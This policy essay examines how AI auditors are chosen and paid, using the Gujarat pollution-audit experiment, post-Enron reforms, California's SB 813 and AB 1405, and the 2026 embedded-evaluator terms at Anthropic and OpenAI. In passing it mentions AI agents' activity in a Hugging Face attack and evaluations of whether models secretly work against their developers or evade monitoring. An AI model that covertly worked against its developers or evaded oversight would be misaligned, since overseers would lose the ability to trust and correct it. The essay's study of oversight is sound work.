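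An auditor's judgement can be distorted even if nobody takes a bribe. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that people who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot judge that client impartially, however sincerely they try. An embedded evaluator who works beside a developer's staff for months would be especially prone to this bias.

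Auditors that compete for developers' business may become more lenient, because developers may prefer lenient auditors. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages were more likely to pass a car when they had more competitors nearby. Companies also pay the agencies that rate their credit. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from the two incumbents, the incumbents' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

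Having more auditors to choose from can be a problem even if all of them are honest. Suppose each has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a certain dangerous model, independently of the others. A developer that can quietly drop unfavourable audits and try again has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass from five auditors, and a 65% chance from ten. Real auditors use similar tests and probably make similar mistakes, so repeated attempts would succeed less often than this. A regime could still discourage them with little effort by making developers register every audit before it starts.

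Rival developers have as much reason to object to lenient auditing as the public does. A developer whose auditor insists on two more months of testing falls behind a competitor whose auditor doesn't, and may look for a more lenient auditor itself.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to remove this conflict of interest comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

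Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and air emissions, and reported to both the factory and the regulator. The written rules included safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

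But the factories hired the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

The study covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and randomly chose the rest for a new one, which made four changes:

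- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

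Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same places soon afterwards. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors put only 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the colleges put 59% above it. Auditors had mostly reported figures a little below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention.

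| Finding | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the particle limit. It can't have worked only by attracting more honest firms, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the factories where the new rules applied. Under those rules, auditors no longer lost clients for filing bad reports.

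About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made almost all of the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so factories slightly over the limit had little reason to cut pollution even when auditors reported it accurately.

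Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but that comparison wasn't randomised. They argued that the parts depend on one another. An auditor whose work wasn't re-checked could take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and auditors who weren't randomly assigned could still win business through a reputation for leniency.

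They also warned that the results might not last, since the people doing the re-checks could eventually collude with the auditors. They roughly estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought about $7,300 in benefits, but called these numbers far from definitive.

### Assigning auditors to AI developers

Gujarat had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked at the factories in the study, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model, and some of them will have ties to the developer. Suppose there are five qualified auditors, but two do other business with the developer, and the developer rejects another because it fears its secrets will leak. Choosing randomly between the remaining two would still help, since the developer could not dismiss the chosen auditor for an unfavourable report. But the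 overseer would find it hard to disqualify a careless auditor with so few replacements.

An auditor also needs much longer to understand a frontier developer than to inspect a factory, where each visit took about a day. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for more than a year in fields where getting to know a client is expensive. In AI, longer assignments would also reduce the number of outsiders who learn a developer's methods. Changing auditors benefits the public by bringing in someone to take a fresh look, but the developer bears the risk that another organisation will leak its secrets. One compromise would be a single, non-renewable term of perhaps three years, so that the auditor would have no next contract to protect.

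Re-checking an AI audit would be easier than re-checking a pollution audit in one respect, because a second team can test exactly the same version of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. It would be harder to decide what a correct audit would have found. Pollution auditors have standard instruments and legal limits, but an AI auditor often has to judge whether the evidence for a model's safety is strong enough, and two competent teams could disagree. If an overseer treated every disagreement as an error, it would encourage auditors to copy one another.

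An AI overseer could test its auditors by planting hidden faults, and base part of each auditor's pay on how many it found. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by the economist David Rahman for secretly changing something and checking whether the inspector reports it. An outside team might test the overseer in the same way. These tests would work best if the planted faults resembled real ones, but nobody can be sure what a capable model's undiscovered faults look like.

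A developer that accepted an assigned auditor would no longer choose who saw its most valuable work. In return, it would know that its rivals had not hired lenient auditors, which it couldn't learn by hiring a strict one itself. The developer with the most secrets to protect would probably be the hardest to persuade. It might accept if it could object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as a staff member's recent job at a competitor, and have a neutral panel decide quickly.

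### Financial audit after Enron

American accounting reform left companies paying their own auditors but put a regulator over them. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts and losses from investors. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting, so Andersen could have lost both kinds of income by displeasing Enron.

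Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the Act, independent directors of a listed company hire its auditor, in place of the managers whose accounts the auditor checks. Auditors cannot sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the partner in charge must change every five years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen also testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly. Congress did not adopt the idea.

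The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose members the SEC appoints and can remove. The board's budget was about $400 million in 2025, mostly from a compulsory fee on listed companies, with larger companies paying more. Brokers also pay a share, and the SEC must approve the budget. A company can't reduce its fee by complaining about an inspection or changing auditors, so this funding arrangement gives the board little reason to please anyone except the SEC.

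Every year the board inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors pick some audits because they look risky and others at random, and check whether the auditor collected enough evidence for its opinion. They found that the auditor had not done so in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors look for risky ones. A company's accounts can also be correct even if its auditor did too little work. Still, these rates are high for a profession that had been inspected for two decades.

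Auditing would probably be worse without inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux compared auditors in foreign countries that allowed the board's inspections with auditors in countries that refused them. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the reported earnings more even though companies still paid their auditors.

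That is encouraging for an AI regime, because it suggests that supervision can make auditors more credible without completely changing who pays them. But investors had money at stake and could study years of company accounts. The public has less reason to follow how well an overseer supervises AI auditors, and might notice poor supervision only after a scandal.

Inspections also depend on surprise. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, recruited staff from the oversight board and used confidential information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect to improve some of the paperwork before inspectors arrived. US prosecutors brought charges in 2018, and KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for this and partly for cheating in its internal training exams. AI developers, auditors and government institutes hire from an even smaller group of specialists,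 so an AI overseer would need to share its inspection plans with only a few people and limit how soon those people could work for an auditor.

A scarcity of auditors weakened discipline in accounting too. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after being convicted of obstructing justice, a conviction the Supreme Court later overturned, and four firms were left to audit most large American companies. In 2005 prosecutors let KPMG avoid a trial over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared reducing the four firms to three. An AI auditor that thought it was irreplaceable could expect similar leniency, so an overseer should probably help new auditors qualify before it needs to punish an existing one.

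### Regulatory markets and verification organisations

Some people want private auditors to do more of the regulator's job. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a proposal for "regulatory markets" in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that could show how they would achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed provider but could choose which one. The government would monitor the results and take away the licences of providers that fell short.

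The proposal rests on the view that officials understand AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules quickly go out of date. If the government sets the required outcomes, private regulators can compete only by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to reach them. That works if officials can measure the outcomes, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe is hard to measure. A private regulator could therefore also compete by reducing safety in ways the government would not notice for years.

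Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a voluntary version. A state would authorise independent verification organisations (IVOs) and set goals for them after hearing from the public. The IVOs would turn these goals into technical criteria and certify models that met the criteria. Companies would want the certificate because customers trusted it or because the state attached some legal protection to it. A model that stopped meeting the criteria would lose its certificate, and an IVO that lost its independence from industry would lose its licence.

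Fathom expects this to make companies compete on safety, with safer companies gaining customers. It also proposes that states recognise one another's standards so that companies don't need fifty certificates. But recognition would let a company shop among states as well as among auditors, and the state with the weakest licensing could set the standard for all of them.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) criticizes the model's central weakness. Under the main American proposals, it says, developers would typically choose and pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that certify them, which gives an IVO a financial reason to lower its standards.

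The risk of losing its licence may not keep an IVO honest, though supporters could argue that it would. Gujarat's auditors risked losing theirs too, and almost a third of their readings were false because hardly anybody checked. Supporters could also argue that reputation would help, since a seal from an IVO known for being strict should be worth more to a developer. Duflo and colleagues did find some signs that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices in Gujarat, but this had not made the system honest. A developer also gains most from a seal when customers believe the tests are strict but they are in fact easy to pass.

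A more promising answer is to change what private regulators are paid for. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled companies and regulators that gradually adopt whichever strategies are most profitable. They found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire. Companies learn to behave well when regulators look closely, so careful regulators catch nobody and earn nothing. They recommended paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. This would still require re-checks to discover what regulators missed.

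An overseer could also keep licensed private auditors but assign them to developers itself. Auditors would then compete for assignments by being accurate, and developers could no longer reward leniency. Companies would lose some of the freedom that attracts them to regulatory markets, but governments would still get most of the expertise they want from such markets.

### Insurance as an alternative

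LawAI would prefer that developers be required to buy liability insurance. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that ignored a danger to win a client would have to pay any resulting claims. Insurers would therefore have a reason to inspect carefully and charge reckless developers more. Insurers have done this in other fields. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, for example, has inspected the boilers it insures since the nineteenth century.

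An insurer's incentive to inspect models thoroughly is weakest for the worst disasters, because the insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion. Society's average loss is $10 billion, but the insurer's is only $50 million. Accepting that risk might cost the insurer less than a thorough inspection.

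Insurers also set prices from past claims, and AI has produced few that would help them estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Insurers cover only harms for which a court would make the developer pay, which leaves out injuries that victims cannot trace to a particular model. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that insurers generally do much less to reduce risk than academics assume, partly because an insurer that discovers how to prevent losses can't easily stop competitors from copying its methods.

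The insurance system for American nuclear plants offers a partial solution. Each operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, all the operators must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Every operator therefore has money at stake in how its competitors run their plants. A shared fund for AI would likewise give developers a reason to want strict auditors at rival companies. Small developers would reasonably object to paying for a large developer's mistake unless contributions depended on size, and the public would still bear any damage above the limit.

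An insurer could base a developer's premium on the findings of an assigned auditor, which would give the developer a financial reason to fix the problems the auditor found.

### Who picks the auditor under current laws and bills

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the original version of California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, would have protected developers from civil claims over a model that a private body had certified. A later version dropped that approach in favour of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system went beyond minimum compliance.

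In August 2026 legislators amended the bill again. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the removal of a planned state commission and of requirements for the state to develop safety standards, but still thought a state framework for IVOs was premature. The governor signed the bill on 9 September. The final law kept the IVO model's private verifiers but dropped most of the public standard-setting meant to guide them.

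The final text of California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the requirements for becoming an independent verification organisation (IVO). Applicants propose their own tests and methods. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer can still decide whom to hire next time, and the IVO's fear of losing that contract is the more serious problem.

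Other parts of SB 813 are more useful. IVOs must report changes in their funding sources every year, and the agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO with a conflict of interest. The working groups that advise on standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but the working groups will give them some say over the auditors who examine their rivals. This may reassure developers more than it reassures the public.

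In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called SB 813 the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation. But LawAI reported that Connecticut had already passed a law in the spring setting up a pilot scheme for IVOs. The state's consumer-protection department can approve up to five IVOs under that scheme.

AB 1405, which California enacted alongside SB 813, regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, anyone who audits the controls that a company needs to comply with the state's AI laws must first register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from taking on a client if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can't audit systems they helped build, or assign to an audit anyone who worked on the matter for the client within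 the past year. Reasonable payment for the audit is not by itself a conflict.

An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law only bars the individuals involved from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore write a lenient report and apply the day after the audit ends. Because developers pay far more than nonprofits, the prospect of a job may influence auditors as much as the audit fee does.

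Under AB 1405, the state agency can investigate complaints about an auditor and remove the auditor from the register. The law also protects an auditor's employees if they report misconduct. But neither California law requires anyone to repeat a sample of an auditor's work, so the agency will mostly depend on people who already know about a bad audit to report it, much as Gujarat's old system did.

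The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 as the successor to a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would make audits compulsory. According to LawAI, the largest developers would have to retain licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Compulsion would stop careless developers from going without an audit, but it would also give developers that want to avoid scrutiny more reason to shop for a lenient IVO.

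In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and ensure that they had enough money and access. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. This would spare smaller companies the cost, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model from independent review.

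| Measure | Status | Who approves auditors | Who chooses and pays them | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The developer, at market rates | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with compulsory registration from 2029 | Auditors register with the same agency | The client | Only if another law requires an audit |
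| Connecticut's pilot | Law, passed in spring 2026 | Consumer-protection department | Typically the developer | No, but a certificate helps in court |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Government licence | Typically the developer | Yes, the largest |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal, June 2026 | Standards from governments and industry | The developer engages one; governments and industry ensure funding | Yes, above the size thresholds |

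The measures focus much more on auditors' qualifications than on how auditors are selected. Qualified auditors can still fear losing a client, as they did in the Gujarat system, which had certificates and degree requirements. Anthropic's call for governments and industry to fund evaluators could lead to a central fund, but that would solve only part of the problem if each developer still chose its own evaluator.

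### METR, Accenture and the present market

METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It relies on donations, including $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. But companies have given it free access to models and computing credits, and much of its work depends on this support.

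METR's experience suggests that auditors depend on developers for more than money. Worries about discouraging future invitations influenced how METR wrote the Hugging Face report, even though no developer had threatened its income. As long as access is voluntary, evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with developers. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and claims that evaluators' incentives sometimes lead them to side with AI companies against regulation. That claim is too sweeping, since a law requiring audits would give evaluators guaranteed access and more work.

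If donations fund an audit, a developer might suspect that donors who worry about AI would reward an alarming report, just as the public might suspect that a developer paying for its own audit would reward a reassuring one. Donations are also unlikely to grow quickly enough to pay for continuous audits at every frontier developer, especially if developers keep hiring away the auditors' staff.

Large professional firms could supply more auditors. Accenture, a consulting company, has hundreds of thousands of employees and long experience of working inside other businesses. But in December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's Claude models and help businesses adopt them. If Accenture found a serious fault in Claude while auditing Anthropic, reporting it would damage a product that its own consultants were recommending to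 clients. If it audited OpenAI instead, OpenAI could reasonably worry about showing its secrets to a competitor's partner.

Under the test in AB 1405, California officials would have to decide whether a partnership like this "would reasonably be expected to impair" an auditor's independence. It's hard to see how they could decide that it wouldn't. Applying the post-Enron limits on consulting for audit clients to AI would exclude many of the firms with enough staff to do the work, since large consultancies tend to have partnerships with several developers. A central pool could make auditing profitable enough for some of them to set up separate audit-only businesses. Until then, the auditors with the fewest commercial ties will mostly be small nonprofits that need a developer's permission to get access.

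## What auditors may see and what they may publish

A developer that admits an auditor must decide what the auditor may see, keep, report to a regulator and publish. It can be generous with one of these permissions and strict with another, although people often call all of them "access".

The auditor could find the fault in the flawed model by using it, but needed training records to discover that an unusual training step had made the safeguards fail. If somebody disputes the finding a year later, the auditor will need to have kept those records. A regulator deciding whether to halt the release needs to know how serious the fault is and whether other models share it, while the public needs some reason to believe the auditor.

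The developer also faces different risks from what auditors see and what they keep. Auditors may later work for a rival and remember what they saw, and thieves may steal anything the auditors kept. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

A developer can reduce the risk of theft by making auditors work only on company computers. But then the developer holds all the evidence, and an auditor cannot easily prove what it saw if the two later disagree. The two could leave a sealed copy of the evidence with a neutral custodian. The auditor could also publish a cryptographic hash of its full report, which is a short code calculated from the text. The hash would reveal practically nothing about the report, but anyone who later obtained the full text could use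 it to check that nobody had altered it.

### AI Assurance Levels

An auditor that has seen little can justify only limited conclusions, but readers of a short public summary may not know how much the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell. The table gives examples of statements an auditor could support at each level.

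| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it could say | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about a particular system | "This model behaved safely in our tests, assuming the company described it accurately" | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | "The company manages these risks adequately, including in models it uses only internally" | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
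| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's systems and procedures | "We checked most of what that judgement depends on ourselves" | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to expose a company that is trying to mislead the auditor | "The company has not deceived us about anything that matters" | Not yet feasible |

Nobody can yet give the assurance in the last row, which matters to rivals as well as to the public. If developers agreed to delay training larger models, a developer that secretly started early would be deceiving its auditor about something important. A lower-level audit might deter cheating if the advantage from starting early were small, but otherwise the agreement would need a kind of audit that does not exist yet.

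Brundage and colleagues also want every audit conclusion to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, an auditor might approve a model on the assumption that only 500 employees can use it, and the approval would end when the company gave customers access. This would protect the public from out-of-date assurances, though the approvals of a developer that updates its models every few weeks might seldom last long.

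Some of the listed authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI models for developers. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations would benefit from greater demand for audits.

### The Hugging Face investigation and the September pledges

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack without any standard terms. Reuters reported that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' activity only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. A less experienced auditor might not have noticed the gaps.

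The assessors also had more material than they could read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. A developer can therefore give an auditor every document it asks for but too little time to understand them.

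Besides the redactions, OpenAI's feedback led METR and Redwood to change the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report. They praised the access they eventually received, and admitted they had worried about deterring later invitations. The admission makes them look more honest, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without that worry.

On 12 September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also expand outsiders' access, giving them access like an employee's. A few days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors, but added that companies should agree on the scope of an assessment beforehand and be able to protect sensitive information. Most of the later dispute was over how far those exceptions went.

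Evaluators and researchers answered on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories asked for at least the following:

- Evaluators must be independent and control what they write. Developers must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.
- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
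- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter and publish evidence, after a redaction process with a time limit.
- Developers must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, though not to customers' sensitive data.

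Accenture sells Claude to clients, so it would probably fail the independence condition. The publication condition is less strict than it sounds, because it allows redactions to protect critical intellectual property interests. A developer that regards its training method as critical could still remove the explanation of the flawed model. The letter's signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but also people from METR and Transluce, which would work under the proposed terms. A developer might therefore see the letter partly as one side's opening position in a negotiation.

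### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Evaluators also learn from a developer's employees, who know which records exist and which results worried their colleagues. On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three people, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information in breach of its procedures, including in work that involved an outside evaluator, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

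The three were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their side. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. All three believed the company had punished them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders.

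OpenAI denied this, saying that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement from the company's research leaders, who wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed with recommendations the three had made in an open letter, such as preserving people's ability to monitor advanced models, and said that OpenAI was completing contracts with outside assessors.

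Outsiders have little evidence for judging the dismissal, because OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. Some facts favour the company. Korbak had written publicly three weeks earlier that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he could say so, which suggests that it tolerated open criticism. Reading an executive's email would also be a serious matter at most companies, though Wang's explanation may be true. But the company dismissed METR's main technical contact within weeks of a damaging report, and he says it gave him no details.

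Even if OpenAI was right about all three, its other employees must now guess how frankly they can talk to an evaluator. The open letter of 18 September would protect evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees who help them. A developer could give staff a written rule on what they may tell evaluators, and let someone independent examine the evidence before it dismisses anyone who has worked with an evaluator. The developer could still punish real leaks, and colleagues would have better grounds for believing that a leak had occurred.

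### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

People familiar with the negotiations over embedded evaluators told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. To prevent leaks, the two sides had discussed having company staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying a file, but would also discourage employees from admitting that a test had gone badly. Few evaluators are qualified, so a ban on working for two developers at once would quickly exhaust the supply.

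On 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms for the outside evaluator METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

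Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share them when a question requires it. METR's team signed binding agreements and works behind an information barrier, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. The barrier matters to every developer METR evaluates, because each must trust METR not to pass its methods to the others.

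These terms meet much of what the evaluators had asked for, but they apply only to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, started in this tier.

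Anthropic presents the lowest tier as a trial period, and a company has some reason to be careful with people it has never worked with. But the public should discount reports from this tier. If Anthropic could block any report it disliked, a series of favourable ones would prove little about its models. Registering assessments in advance would help here too, because readers could see which ones never led to a published report.

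Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect. Bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential and report to a regulator that can order the bank to make changes. METR can tell the public what it finds, but cannot require Anthropic to act on its findings.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

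A month later, OpenAI also made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and versions of models saved during training.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company would notice. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes the limits on Apollo's access. The table compares these limits with METR's terms at Anthropic.

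| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and records | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors can see, with a few categories excluded | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which may withhold material for security, technical or commercial reasons |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like a colleague working on the same risks | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo sends follow-up questions on confidential matters through the company |
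| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| Right of reply | METR can publicly challenge a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

According to a statement quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule might stop an offhand or mistaken remark from becoming a published finding. But an employee who knows that something went wrong may be the only source, and OpenAI decides both whether Apollo meets that person and whether to confirm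 what they say.

The other agreements differ. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access and also plans to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate, with access to models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, which may be useful but has little to do with outside scrutiny.

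Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI approve team members, choose interviewees or offer each assessor different terms. The complaint about different terms is the weakest, since a group studying a model's inner workings needs different material from one reviewing release decisions. The complaint about interviewees is stronger, because OpenAI's own senior risk assessors can presumably choose whom they talk to, so Apollo has less access than an employee would, and this limits what it can find out.

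Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but said that the agreements did not meet Altman's September commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the commitment. The Accord is so vague about evaluation that almost any serious assessment would satisfy it. In OpenAI's defence, the company signed the agreements voluntarily and called them a first phase. If it set a date for the next phase, it would be easier to tell whether it is starting slowly or backing away from the commitment.

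The difference between the two companies also makes acceptance harder. Anthropic now takes more risk with its secrets than OpenAI does, and could reasonably ask why it should continue if OpenAI doesn't do the same. Common minimum terms would remove that objection. In their letter, the evaluators pointed to an existing set, the AEF-1 standard, which a few organisations had started to use.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

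Chemical companies have let inspectors check what they make without showing them how they make it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) into ordinary commercial plants, because many industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. These plants often use processes that competitors would like to copy.

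Suppose a company claims that a plant makes only pesticide. Its government declares the plant to the OPCW, and inspectors compare production records with that declaration, tour the site and sometimes take samples. They need to know whether the plant has produced a nerve agent and whether the raw materials that came in match the pesticide that went out, but not which catalyst or temperature makes the process profitable.

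The treaty protects everything else through an arrangement it calls managed access. The most detailed rules for managed access cover challenge inspections, which one government can demand at a site in another country. The inspected side may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to showing whether particular chemicals are present, and software can hide anything in a sample that is not on a list of relevant chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts in another way.

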